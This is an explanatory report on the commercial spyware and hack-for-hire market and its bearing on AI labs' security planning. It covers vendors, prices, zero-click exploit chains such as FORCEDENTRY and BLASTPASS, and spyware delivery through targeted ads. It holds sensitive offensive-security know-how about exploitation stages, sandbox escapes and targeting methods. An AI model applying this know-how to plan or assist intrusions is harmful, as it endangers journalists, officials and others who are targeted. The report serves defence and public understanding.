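# Commercial spyware vendors and hack-for-hire firms, and what they mean for AI labs

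## What do private hacking firms sell, and who buys it?

Private hacking firms break into phones, computers and online accounts for paying customers, or sell customers the means to do it themselves. The best-known firms sell phone spyware to governments, which use it against suspected criminals and terrorists, but also journalists, opposition politicians and one another's officials. Others work for companies, parties to lawsuits and rich individuals. Diplomats call this trade the market in "commercially available cyber intrusion capabilities". The phrase comes from a declaration that states, companies and researchers agreed to at a British and French conference in February 2024. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025) reproduces the declaration with working definitions.

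John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, told US lawmakers that less than twenty years earlier only a few states could hack phones invisibly at nearly any scale (Scott-Railton, 2022, *John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*). He called these states "Tier A" and included the United States, Britain, France, Israel, Russia, China and Australia among them. Their universities can train the people they need. Since then a second group has appeared, the "pay-to-play" governments, which lack such universities but can pay for the capability.

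### How a break-in works

Phones run apps in a sandbox, a restricted area designed to keep a flaw in an app from exposing the rest of the device. The sandbox itself may have a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is code or data that uses a vulnerability to make a device do what the attacker wants. A vulnerability is a zero-day if attackers are already using it before a fix is available. Once a fix is out, the vulnerability is called an n-day, and exploits for it work only on devices that have not installed the fix.

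An attacker who breaks into a phone by sending it a malicious message will need several exploits, together called an exploit chain. The first takes over the program that processes the message, another gets past the phone's internal protections, and perhaps a third gains full control of the system. Once the chain has worked, the attacker can run an implant, a spying program that copies files and listens to conversations. In a zero-click attack, the phone processes the message automatically, so the user doesn't have to do anything. In a one-click attack, the user has to tap a link.

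*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, describes a real chain on Android phones that used a flaw in the part of Chrome that draws web pages, then one in a graphics library, then one in the graphics driver. Several of the chains that came to light in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities, partly because phone makers keep adding internal security barriers.

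The phone's owner notices nothing, and the operator can be far away. Scott-Railton gives the example of a phone on a bedside table at two in the morning, with the operator on another continent. Pegasus, the best-known implant, can read texts, emails, photos and notes. It can also read messages from encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, because encryption protects messages between phones and the implant is on the phone itself. It can switch on the microphone and camera, and copy the tokens that keep the phone logged in to cloud accounts, so the attacker may be able to keep reading those accounts long after the implant is gone.

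### Four kinds of seller

Firms that sell very different things are often all called "spyware" companies. The Pall Mall definitions distinguish two kinds by who does the hacking. A hacking-as-a-service company supplies the capability, and often the servers behind it, while the customer usually picks the targets and reads the results. Hackers-for-hire use their own tools, know whom they are attacking and sometimes choose the victims themselves. The rest of the trade consists of contractors and dealers in exploits.

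| Seller | What the customer gets | Usual buyer | Skill | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendor | An implant and the exploit chains that deliver it | Governments, nominally nobody else | Very high at the vendor; the customer needs little | NSO Group (Israel) |
| Hack-for-hire firm | The contents of chosen people's accounts or devices | Companies, litigants, wealthy individuals, some states | Moderate; more deception and known flaws than zero-days | BellTroX (India) |
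| State-linked contractor | Intrusions on a government's behalf, or the staff and tools for them | Usually the contractor's own government | Varies widely | i-Soon (China) |
| Exploit broker | A single vulnerability or exploit | Governments, spyware vendors, other brokers | High among the researchers who supply it; the broker mainly needs contacts | Operation Zero (Russia) |

The first two rows differ widely in skill. Reed (2023), summarising a report by Google's threat analysts, describes hack-for-hire work as hands-on and reliant on security flaws that are already public. BellTroX is an example. The encyclopedia article *Hack-for-hire operation* describes it as an Indian IT company whose founders had worked for an older one, Appin.

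Brokers are harder to see. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a March 2026 brief that draws on anonymous interviews with people in the trade, describes them as dealers who buy vulnerabilities or pieces of exploits from researchers and resell them, sometimes through a chain of other brokers. A reseller, by contrast, takes a finished product, bundles it with training and technical support, and often renames it.

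"Contractor" is the loosest of these terms. In defence and intelligence, it can cover brokers and resellers as well as the big companies that assemble whole systems. In the narrower sense, a state-linked contractor carries out intrusions for a government or supplies the tools for them, and even Tier A states depend on such contractors. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) examines whether the United States has a good enough supply chain to hack abroad as much as it may want to, and compares it with its rival China.

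Firms also change rows. RCS Lab, an Italian company, began by reselling another firm's spyware and later made its own.

### The customers

Governments are the main customers, and most governments may now be among them. In January 2025 Michael Casey, then head of the US government's counterintelligence centre, told Breaking Defense (2025) that "nearly 100" nations had bought advanced phone spyware and were using it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the number at around 100 in April 2026, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). The exact count is probably classified, and the two most recent estimates are too rough to show whether it is still rising.

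Governments buy spyware partly because they have limited capacity at home, according to the Atlantic Council's interviewers. Citizen Lab's evidence fits poorly with vendors' usual claim that their products are for fighting crime and terrorism. Its researchers reviewed all the targeting they could find that used one exploit over one period, and a substantial share of it looked like states spying on other states. They also notified the British government of a Pegasus infection inside the prime minister's office. At least nine US officials reportedly had Pegasus on their phones in 2021, and Apple seems to have been the first to notice.

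It is less certain whether private buyers can get the same tools. Casey said that criminal and ransomware groups increasingly can, but the public evidence is weaker than that claim. Scott-Railton described one suggestive case in Mexico, where somebody used Pegasus against a government health researcher, a consumer advocate and an anti-obesity campaigner who had all pushed for a higher soda tax. Citizen Lab speculated, on circumstantial evidence, that someone with a financial interest in soft drinks had requested or directed the hacking. If so, that person could have gone through a contact at an agency that was an NSO customer, without being a customer themselves.

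### From Hacking Team to 2026

Two European companies set the pattern in the early 2010s. Gamma Group made FinFisher, and Hacking Team, in Italy, made Remote Control System. Both said they served law enforcement, but researchers soon found their tools on the devices of dissidents and reporters. Hacking Team's was used against Ethiopian journalists living in Virginia. By 2012, RCS Lab was reselling Hacking Team's system to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) traced those sales in *Mythical Beasts*, an earlier Atlantic Council study that maps the market's companies and investors. They could do so only because outsiders had hacked Hacking Team and published its files.

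NSO Group then overtook both. By 2018, Citizen Lab had traced suspected Pegasus operations to 45 countries. In 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, analysed one of NSO's zero-click exploits and concluded that the company's capabilities rivalled those previously thought to be limited to a handful of states.

The Pegasus Project, a July 2021 investigation led by Amnesty International and the journalism group Forbidden Stories, worked from a list of phone numbers that NSO's customers appeared to have selected as possible targets. The list may have included ten prime ministers, three presidents and a king, although a listed number did not prove that the phone was infected. That November, the US government put NSO and a second Israeli vendor, Candiru, on the Entity List, its export blacklist. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) judged that the blacklisting nearly bankrupted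 NSO but did fairly little harm to the rest of the industry, because governments went to other suppliers. Many chose Predator, spyware from a firm called Cytrox.

Mostly the same companies are in business in 2026, some under new owners. Bastión's *El spyware israelí no desaparece* reports a Citizen Lab finding that Pegasus is still active in Serbia. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) describes the February convictions in Greece of four people linked to Intellexa, the company that sold Predator there, including its founder, Tal Dilian. Yet Google's analysts wrote a week later that Intellexa was still delivering very capable spyware to customers who pay well. Paragon, whose spyware Graphite the Italian government used against human rights defenders, now has an American owner. *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026) says that the investment firm AE Industrial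 Partners bought Paragon in 2024 and merged it with a company called REDLattice. Hacking Team is still in business as Memento Labs, and Candiru found an American investor in early 2025 while still on the American blacklist.

Graham and colleagues count 561 entities in 46 countries between 1992 and 2024, including investors, suppliers, resellers and individuals as well as vendors. Apple's spyware warnings are another sign of the market's reach. *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that members of the German parliament and government officials were among those who received the latest round, though nobody had confirmed an infection by early November.

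### What the money multiplies

A capability multiplier is a bought tool or service that lets an attacker do more than its own staff could, most obviously by adding skill. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Britain's cyber agency judged some products on this market to be on a par with the work of government hacking groups that year. In 2022, Scott-Railton thought the industry probably could not match the US government, but that some companies were getting closer.

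Google's analysts tracked 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 and, for the first time, attributed more of them to spyware vendors and their customers than to state espionage groups. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* gives the split as 18 to 15, including likely cases; Cybersecurity Dive gives 15 to 12, presumably without them. Both counts cover only the 42 zero-days that Google could attribute. They also don't show that vendors and their customers carried out more operations than states did. Vendors mainly target phones and browsers, where one successful attack can require three zero-days, whereas states put much of their effort into network equipment, where a single flaw may be enough. The figures do show that customers can now buy a capability that was once a sign of a well-resourced state.

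Buying also saves time, because the vendor recruits researchers, finds flaws, writes the exploits and starts again whenever a patch closes a flaw. A government that builds its own phone-hacking unit has to do all of this itself. James Sadowski, one of the Google analysts, told Cybersecurity Dive that vendors often sell "turn-key solutions for the entire attack life cycle", and Casey described some of the products as plug and play.

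Buyers also get deniability. Google's analysts say that hack-for-hire groups conceal the client's role in corporate espionage, which is presumably much of what the client is paying for. With spyware, if several governments license the same implant, finding it on a phone identifies the maker but not the customer. Middlemen obscure the sales further. Graham and colleagues identify ten resellers or brokers in Mexico alone, some of which appear to have written misleading contracts that hid both the product and NSO's name.

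The number of targets also grows, by more than the number of licences in a contract might suggest. Citizen Lab believes NSO often sells Pegasus by the licence, each covering one infected phone at a time. Customers seem to infect a phone briefly, take what they want and move the licence to the next person. With ten licences and infections that last a week, a customer could infect phones 520 times in a year. Some of those would be repeat infections of the same person (one journalist in El Salvador was infected more than forty times), but Scott-Railton estimates that ten licences could still reach hundreds of people.

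This matters to AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because organisations usually plan their security by sorting attackers into tiers by skill, money and access, then defending against the tiers that seem likely to attack. The research institute RAND has done this sorting for AI labs. The method appeals partly because defenders can estimate an attacker's abilities from who it is. For example, a lab can plan for a clumsy attack from a small country's intelligence service, which has few good hackers, and for even less from a rival company, which has none.

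If an attacker can buy skill, a defender cannot work out what the attacker can do from who the attacker is. For phones, that shortcut no longer works for any government that can pay and find a willing vendor. It is also less reliable than it was for companies and private individuals, but how much less is hard to estimate, because the leading vendors say they refuse such customers and the soda case is only a suspected exception.

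## How does a zero-click attack take over a phone?

A phone processes data from strangers automatically. Anyone who knows its number can send it a message, and the phone starts processing the message before the owner sees it, for instance to prepare a picture preview. A zero-click attack hides an exploit in that data. The exploit usually gives the attacker control of only the program that opened it, so most of the attacker's effort goes into taking over the rest of the phone without the owner noticing.

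### The stages

An attacker usually needs only a phone number or account name to reach the phone. Samuel Groß of Project Zero built a research attack on iMessage, Apple's messaging service, that could take control of an iPhone within a few minutes using only the phone number or email address behind the owner's Apple account (Groß, 2020). Apple fixed the flaw in August 2019.

The table below follows an attack from that point to the clean-up.

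| Stage | What the attacker has to do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Find a number, account or advertising identifier that leads to the right phone | Very little |
| Delivery | Send data that the phone will open by itself | Filters that block some senders and file types |
| First flaw | Turn a mistake in the program that reads the data into control of that program | Safety checks on memory, and the random placement of programs in it |
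| Sandbox escape | Move from that program into one with more privileges | The sandbox |
| Control of the operating system | Take over the kernel, the core that decides what every other program may do | The separation between kernel and apps, and hardware checks on memory |
| Installing the implant | Download and start the spying program | Signature checks, which stop the phone from running unapproved software |
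| Sending data out | Copy files and recordings to a server | Network monitoring, if anyone is doing it |
| Removing traces | Delete the message, the files and the logs | Backups and logs that the attacker can't reach |

One exploit is rarely enough because a flaw gives the attacker only the powers of the program that contains it. The program that decodes pictures for iMessage doesn't need to read WhatsApp chats or switch on the microphone, so the phone blocks it from doing either. An attacker who has taken it over still needs another exploit to reach a more powerful part of the system. These chains of exploits break easily. An exploit often depends on the exact phone model and operating system version, and a fix for any one flaw in the chain can stop the whole attack until the spyware vendor finds a replacement.

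Even the first flaw is hard to use. Phones load programs at random places in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which part to overwrite. Attackers who work through a web page can get around this by including a small program in the page that reads memory and adjusts the attack as it runs. A picture in a text message can't normally contain a program, so an attacker who sends one can't use this method.

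The later stages leave evidence outside the phone because the spyware has to send stolen data to a server. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) traces the servers behind Paragon's Graphite. Some were cloud servers that Paragon or its customers had probably rented, and others seemed to be on the premises of Paragon and its government customers. The investigation began with a tip about a single domain name, which led to a server with unusual security certificates. The researchers could then look for other servers with similar certificates.

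### FORCEDENTRY

Outsiders rarely obtain a zero-click exploit, so most detailed public knowledge of them comes from a few captured samples. The best documented is FORCEDENTRY, which NSO Group used to install Pegasus. Citizen Lab (2021) discovered it while analysing a Saudi activist's phone, and believed it had been in use since at least February 2021. It worked on the latest iPhones, and the flaw it exploited also affected Macs and Apple Watches. By that estimate, NSO's customers could use it for at least seven months before Apple released a fix on 13 September.

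Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Project Zero then published two long analyses of the exploit, in December 2021 and March 2022. It arrived as iMessage attachments, which were PDF documents with names ending in ".gif", the format used for short looping animations. The phone's image software ignored the names and worked out the format from the contents. According to Willison's (2021) summary of the first analysis, *A deep dive into an NSO zero-click iMessage exploit*, iMessage was passing incoming images to a collection of decoders, one of which could read PDFs containing pictures in an old format called JBIG2.

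JBIG2 is a format for compressing scanned black-and-white pages. People rarely send such pages by text message, but every iPhone had a JBIG2 decoder. Before decoding a picture, it added up how much memory the pieces would need, and this calculation had a flaw. NSO's file made the total too big for the space that held it, so it wrapped round to a small number, like a car's mileage counter going past its last digit. The decoder then set aside too little memory and wrote past the end of it.

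After an overflow of this kind, an attacker normally still has to work out which part of memory to target, and NSO's developers used the picture format itself to do this. In a black-and-white picture, each pixel is a single bit. A JBIG2 file contains drawing commands that can combine two patches of pixels by simple rules, for example that a pixel in the result is black only if it is black in both patches. Computer chips do arithmetic with the same kind of rules. Ordinarily the commands can only change the picture, but after the overflow they could also change other parts of the program's memory. The developers combined more than 70,000 of them to make a small virtual computer that could add and compare numbers and search through memory. SecurityWeek quotes Beer and Groß calling the exploit "one of the most technically sophisticated exploits we've ever seen".

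All this happened inside the sandbox. The second analysis, Beer and Groß (2022), covers the escape, which worked differently. The small computer's only job was to make the phone carry out an instruction hidden in the same file. NSO's developers had written the instruction in a language that Apple gives programmers for filtering lists, for instance to pick out the names that begin with "t". Since 2007, that language had also been able to call other functions in the phone's software, so a filter could do nearly anything a program could.

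The hidden instruction found the fake GIF among the phone's temporary files and deleted it. It then passed a second instruction to the program that manages the mobile connection, which runs outside the sandbox. Apple had anticipated something like this, so a filter sent from one program to another stays switched off until the receiving program approves it. But the attack's developers found a piece of Apple's own code, apparently meant for prototypes, that approved and ran any filter without checking its contents.

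The second instruction looked up the phone's exact model and operating system version and sent both to a server. The server was on CloudFront, Amazon's service for delivering web content, so the traffic would have been hard to tell from an ordinary website's. The server sent back an encrypted package, which the instruction decrypted and ran. Beer and Groß couldn't follow the attack any further, so their analyses don't cover how NSO took over the kernel or installed Pegasus.

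Every step of the escape used a feature of the phone more or less as Apple had built it, without corrupting memory. Beer and Groß found it hard to tell where the features ended and the vulnerabilities began. Much recent work on phone security aims to prevent memory corruption, but two of the best protections of that kind, pointer authentication and memory tagging, would have had no effect on this half of the attack. Apple responded by sharply limiting what filters can do, starting with iOS 15.1.

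The exploit deleted the file from the phone's temporary folder, but Citizen Lab found copies in a backup of the activist's phone. Apple used those copies to fix the flaw.

### How delivery has changed

Apple introduced BlastDoor, a tightly restricted compartment where iPhones process incoming messages, in 2020. FORCEDENTRY succeeded partly because iMessage still handled GIFs outside BlastDoor. Apple has since moved GIF handling into it.

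A later NSO exploit, BLASTPASS, seems to have got round BlastDoor in another way. On 7 September 2023 Apple issued an emergency update for two flaws, one in its image software and one in Wallet, the app that stores tickets and bank cards. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) recounts that on the same day Citizen Lab connected both flaws to an NSO exploit it had caught on the phone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. The attack hid a malicious picture in a Wallet pass and sent the pass through iMessage. It worked on iOS 16.6, then the latest version, and required nothing from the victim. The Wallet flaw presumably mattered because it brought the picture to a decoder outside BlastDoor. The picture was in the WebP format, and many other programs share the same WebP decoder, so Google had to fix the same flaw in Chrome.

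In early 2025, Paragon's customers reached iPhones by another route, which Apple described as a logic error in how the phones processed a photo or video shared through an iCloud link. Apple fixed the error in February but did not say so until June. On 29 April it warned a group of iPhone users that advanced spyware had targeted them. Citizen Lab then examined the phones of two journalists in the group and found evidence of Paragon's spyware, Graphite, on both. Graphite's operators had also targeted people through WhatsApp, which announced in January 2025 that it had stopped a zero-click attack with the spyware and warned about 90 people.

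A separate attack that came to light in August 2025 needed a flaw in WhatsApp and another in Apple's software. WhatsApp syncs a person's phone and computer by sending messages between them, but it did not fully check who had sent those messages. An attacker could therefore make the app fetch content from a web address the attacker chose. Apple's image software had a flaw that let a malicious picture corrupt memory. The attacker could use the WhatsApp flaw to get the picture onto the phone, then the Apple flaw to take over the program that opened it. WhatsApp warned fewer than 200 people and did not name the spyware vendor.

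These attacks differ in how they get data to the phone, but all of them use code that handles pictures or videos. This code suits attackers because people expect to receive photos from anyone, there are dozens of formats, and some of the decoders are decades old. Apple can fix flaws in the decoders as they come to light, but it can't realistically stop iPhones from opening pictures.

Fixes have not put NSO out of business either. In October 2026, Citizen Lab reported with high confidence that a recent victim of NSO's Pegasus spyware in Serbia was Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the country's student movement.

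Some customers use one-click attacks, which require the target to tap a link. These are cheaper to build than zero-click attacks but depend on deceiving the target. Intellexa's Predator spyware traditionally relied almost entirely on them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*, which summarises research by Amnesty International. The same research, from December 2025, found that Intellexa had been working on ways to infect phones without a tap, including one that used online advertisements.

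### Infection through advertisements

Attackers have long used websites to reach people who won't open a stranger's message. In 2020 somebody planted malicious code on the websites of the Iranian embassy in Abu Dhabi and Middle East Eye, a London news outlet. ESET (2021), a security company, linked the campaign to the Israeli vendor Candiru. Coruna, a collection of exploits that later spread far beyond its first known user, also reached some victims through compromised websites. The drawback is that the attacker has to break into a site and then wait for the right person to visit it.

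Advertising lets an attacker reach a target without waiting. Ad companies auction many of the ad spaces on websites and in apps in the fraction of a second before the page appears. To run the auction, they send potential buyers a description of the person who is about to see the ad. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, explains that this can include device identifiers, the internet address and sometimes a precise location. A buyer can therefore bid to show an ad to one particular person. The ad can also contain code that runs as soon as it appears on the screen.

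On 15 October 2026 Citizen Lab and Confiant, an online advertising security company, published parallel investigations of Discover-Tech, an Israeli firm that had made a business out of this technique, which Citizen Lab calls AdFection. Discover-Tech describes itself as an advertising company, but Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* reports no evidence that it did any legitimate advertising. A co-founder of two surveillance firms sat on its board until 2025. Its shareholders included a company linked to Sara Hamou, whom a Greek court sentenced to eight years in prison over the Intellexa scandal, pending appeal.

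Discover-Tech sold spyware vendors access to a platform called Controlium, which let them pick a target by internet address, browser identifier or the advertising identifier that a phone gives to apps. They didn't necessarily need to know the identifier in advance. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) describes another user of Discover-Tech's software, whom the researchers named Dark Cartographer. Dark Cartographer exploited weaknesses at mobile carriers to match advertising identifiers to phone numbers.

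According to EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026), when an ad appeared, its code contacted Discover-Tech's server, which apparently used the internet address and advertising identifier to check whether the user was a target. Most users were not, and their devices received no executable code. If the user was a target, the server sent a script that ran without a click. The device then connected to a Candiru server, which checked the device before any further profiling or infection. Because Discover-Tech sent the script from its own server and only to targets, the companies that sold and displayed the ads never handled any malicious code.

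Candiru now operates as Integrity Labs, after its American investor, Integrity Partners, reportedly paid $30 million for it. It has often changed its name. Recorded Future's *Tracking Candiru’s DevilsTongue Spyware in Multiple Countries* lists two earlier names, DF Associates (2017) and Grindavik Solutions (2018).

The evidence that Candiru attacked Al Jazeera through Discover-Tech's ads is unusually good. The broadcaster gave Citizen Lab its network logs, which repeatedly showed a device contacting Discover-Tech, then Candiru's checking server, then one of the servers that control Candiru's spyware. The researchers also recovered a spyware file from one of the broadcaster's devices. Discover-Tech had left the source code for Controlium exposed on the internet, along with nearly four billion records of its bids for ads. Other findings are inferences, as Rijo points out, including the claim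 that Discover-Tech exists mainly to connect spyware vendors with the advertising industry.

Press reports disagree about the number of victims. Smalley wrote that the ads infected devices belonging to at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists. *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (Heer, 2026) quotes a CBC News report of 45 infected devices. But the Committee to Protect Journalists' headline, *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026), mentions only "targeting", and EconoTimes states that 45 is not a count of confirmed infections. Citizen Lab's summary says with high confidence that devices at Al Jazeera were both targeted and infected. The safest conclusion is that Candiru's customers targeted at least 45 devices in 2024 and 2025 and infected some of them. These may have belonged to fewer than 45 journalists, since one person can own several devices.

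The ads reached much further, appearing on nearly 200,000 websites and apps between March and June 2026, including Duolingo, Yahoo Mail and Viber. Citizen Lab found signs of them on NATO's networks, and Confiant found signs on those of the US Department of Defense, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Criminal Court. But an ad can appear on a device without infecting it, and neither Citizen Lab nor Confiant reported how many officials' devices were compromised. According to Citizen Lab, the ads also made millions of devices contact Candiru's servers, probably so that Candiru could track them and look for targets.

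The case is also weaker evidence about phones than most of the coverage suggests. The spyware file from Al Jazeera was for Windows computers. The logs and the Controlium code are evidence that the same method can reach phones, but they don't include a captured phone implant. Soon afterwards, *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap* (Sabin, 2026) reported new research on ads that secretly install spyware on iPhones. On 20 November Confiant described an ad campaign called MoldyRoost, in which just opening the page behind an ad could compromise an iPhone with an outdated operating system. If the victim has to tap the ad to reach that page, MoldyRoost is a one-click attack.

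Google cut off Discover-Tech's access to its ad auctions after the investigation. The industry body IAB Europe removed the firm from its list of approved vendors on 8 October. Both had listed Discover-Tech for almost six years.

### Was it the first?

Some headlines called AdFection the first zero-click spyware attack seen in real use, including that of Woollacott (2026), *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware*. The article itself attributes a narrower claim to Citizen Lab, whose *Exposing AdFection* claims only the first public confirmation of zero-click spyware "delivered via targeted ads".

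Zero-click attacks were in use several years before AdFection, including against Al Jazeera itself, so the broader claim is wrong. In December 2020 Citizen Lab reported that hackers had put Pegasus on the phones of the broadcaster's staff with an iMessage exploit that needed no tap. It traced the delivery to Apple's servers, which deliver all iMessages. CyberScoop's *Zero-click iPhone exploit, NSO Group spyware used to target Mideast journalists* counts 36 devices and says the hackers were suspected of working for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS also came before the AdFection attacks of 2024 and 2025, and the Graphite and WhatsApp attacks became public more than a year before AdFection did.

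The narrower claim is better supported. The idea was already public. The Conversation discussed a 2023 report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that a company called Insanet had developed a way to deliver spyware through ad networks and had the Israeli government's permission to sell it. But those reports, like the Intellexa leak, described what companies could do or offered to do, while Citizen Lab had logs and a spyware file from an actual victim.

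### What the implant can do, and what a restart removes

Once the implant controls the operating system, it can use almost anything on the phone that the owner can, and some things the owner never sees. This includes messages, files, saved passwords, the phone's location, the microphone and camera, and both sides of calls made through encrypted apps.

Spyware can also use the victim's online accounts. Microsoft found in 2021 that Candiru's Windows implant could use a victim's logged-in sessions on sites such as Facebook and Gmail to read messages and collect photos. On some of those sites, it could also send messages as the victim. Coming from the victim's real account, such a message would be a convincing way to get a colleague to open a malicious link.

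Restarting a phone often removes the implant, because a restart clears temporary memory and a modern phone checks its system software against the maker's signatures as it starts. Making an implant survive a restart takes further exploits and leaves more for investigators to find. Many phone implants aren't built to survive one. If the attack needs no tap, the operator can send it again, and the owner is no more likely to notice the second time. Installing an update is better protection if it fixes one of the flaws in the chain.

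A restart is much less useful on a computer. Candiru's Windows implant changed the system's settings so that the implant would start again whenever the computer did. On any device, the attacker still has the passwords and files copied before the restart.

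## What does near-state phone hacking cost, and what does the buyer get?

A government that buys phone spyware usually pays for a complete system of servers, software, training and a supply of working exploits. The best-documented prices for a first year run from about $7 million to about €14 million, for ten to twenty phones at a time. Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit that WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, brought against NSO Group in 2019 and won. NSO had to hand over training material and product descriptions, and its executives testified under oath. Most of the rest comes from leaked Intellexa documents.

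### What the licence covers

Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) uses the court documents to reconstruct how a customer operates the spyware. An operator opens a case in a web dashboard and enters the target's phone number. Pegasus then checks whether the number belongs to a smartphone, which operating system the phone runs, which network it is on and whether it has apps such as WhatsApp.

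It also checks the request against the licence, which limits the number of different targets, the number of phones infected at once and the countries where the customer may attack. Both the phone number's country code and the phone's current location count, so a customer may be unable to infect a local phone while its owner is travelling. Most customers can't attack phones in the United States or Israel, which would protect most staff of American AI labs while they are in the country. But this is NSO's policy, not a technical limit, and customers can license more countries if NSO and, most likely, the export authority agree.

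Yaron Shohat, NSO's chief executive, said in testimony published by Meta (2025) that Pegasus has never let customers pick which zero-click exploit to use, because "customers don't care which vector they use" as long as they get their intelligence. Once the implant is running, the operator can browse the stolen data by type and schedule tasks in advance, such as turning on the microphone when the target's calendar shows an important meeting. For targets who are too careful to attack directly, NSO suggests in its training material "close-circle infection", which means infecting the people around them. Amnesty International notes that these could include colleagues, friends and relatives.

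Customers also pay for replacements, because an exploit can suddenly stop working. In December 2018 an NSO support employee warned colleagues that Hummingbird, NSO's family of WhatsApp exploits, was failing on every attempt because of changes to WhatsApp's servers. In testimony released by Meta (2025), NSO executive Ramon Eshkar confirmed that the company's researchers got Hummingbird working again after at least one such change. Another WhatsApp update broke it in May 2019. Eshkar told colleagues that staff were withdrawing the exploit from customers, because any new attempt would fail and leave evidence, and that the company was working on the next exploit.

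Intellexa promised less in *Predator Premium National System* (2021), a leaked sales proposal. It includes a year of updates but commits Intellexa to supporting a phone or software version only once the company has found a way to attack it. A customer could therefore pay for months when Predator could not hack the newest phones.

### Documented prices

Sarit Bizinsky Gil, NSO's vice president of global business operations, gave the Pegasus prices below from memory in testimony that Meta (2025) published. The Predator prices come from the 2021 proposal.

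| | Pegasus in Europe, 2018–2020 | Predator, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic price, for attacks that need a tap | About $7 million | €13.6 million |
| Phones infected at once | 15 | 20 |
| Successful infections included | Not disclosed | 400 |
| Attacks that need no tap | $1–1.5 million extra | €950,000 extra, and only through Wi-Fi equipment near the target |
| Targets abroad | Perhaps $1–2 million extra | €3.5 million extra |
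| An implant that survives a restart | Not disclosed | €2.4 million extra |
| Another 100 infections | Not disclosed | €900,000 |
| Second year of updates and support | Not disclosed | 25% of the contract price |

Zero-click attacks added only 14 to 21 percent to the Pegasus price, although they are much harder to build than attacks that need the target to tap something. NSO could presumably charge so little because it spread the cost of each exploit over many customers. Another reason for the separate price, according to Gil, was that many older customers had signed before NSO had any zero-click attacks, so it sold these to them as an upgrade. She accepted that some customers might have paid more than $7 million for 15 phones.

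Intellexa's price included installation, round-the-clock support and training for up to ten people. The training consisted of two courses of two weeks each, followed by three days every quarter. The company promised to deliver the equipment within 90 days of the down payment and expected installation to take up to two more weeks. On that schedule, a government with no phone-hacking unit could have a working system in under four months, though its staff would still have to learn to use it.

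In a later offer, which leaked in 2022, Intellexa asked for €8 million. SecurityWeek reported that the price covered ten phones at once and 100 infections in total, again with attacks that require a tap from the target.

These are asking prices, and buyers may have bargained. Far less is public about what governments paid. The Jerusalem Post, citing court records, reported that the CIA and the FBI together paid NSO $7.6 million. The FBI bought Pegasus for testing, and the CIA's money reportedly went towards a purchase by Djibouti. In September 2024 the US immigration agency, ICE, signed a one-year, $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary. The public contract record lists a licence, hardware and training but not the number of phones, so outsiders can't tell whether Paragon was cheaper than its rivals or ICE bought less.

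### What one target costs

Under the 2021 Predator offer, each target would cost €34,000 if the customer paid the full €13.6 million, bought no extras, used all 400 infections in the first year and infected a different person each time. This rough figure leaves out the salaries of the customer's own staff and the cost of the cloud servers and domain names, which Intellexa expected the customer to provide.

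The assumption of one infection per person is the shakiest. The basic implant doesn't survive a restart, and infecting the phone again presumably uses up another of the 400 infections. If each target takes four infections, the customer can spy on 100 people at €136,000 each. Paying €2.4 million more for an implant that survives restarts would bring the total to €16 million. If one infection per person were then enough, the customer could spy on 400 people at €40,000 each.

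Another way to compare products is by cost per phone per day. Twenty phones for 365 days makes 7,300 phone-days, so Predator cost about €1,860 per phone-day at full use. Pegasus, with $1.5 million added for zero-click attacks, cost about $1,550 per phone-day if the price covered one year. Gil's published testimony doesn't specify the period, but a year is plausible because Šturmová (2025), in *Pegasus Spyware Targeted Over 1,200 WhatsApp Users, Court Documents Show*, reports that NSO charged up to $6.8 million a year for its WhatsApp tool.

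Averages are misleading for a buyer who cares about one person. A government that bought Predator only to spy on a single foreigner would have paid €17.1 million, because it would need the whole system and the foreign option. A government that already had both could buy another 100 infections for €9,000 each. So a government that already owns a system is much more likely to target a person of minor interest than a government that would have to buy one first.

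### Where the exploits come from

Vendors develop some exploits themselves and buy others, often through brokers when they are missing part of an exploit chain. The people interviewed for the Atlantic Council's 2026 brief said the trade runs on reputation and word of mouth. A good broker knows what government and private buyers want, and can bundle parts from several researchers so that the vendor doesn't have to negotiate with each of them.

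Around 2022, brokers were advertising payments of up to $2 million for a complete exploit chain that worked against iPhones or Android phones without any action from the user, according to The Tech Outlook. In September 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million. In April 2024, Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days. These figures suggest that prices are rising, but they are poor evidence of how much, because they are maximum offers rather than completed sales and a broker can name a large sum partly for publicity.

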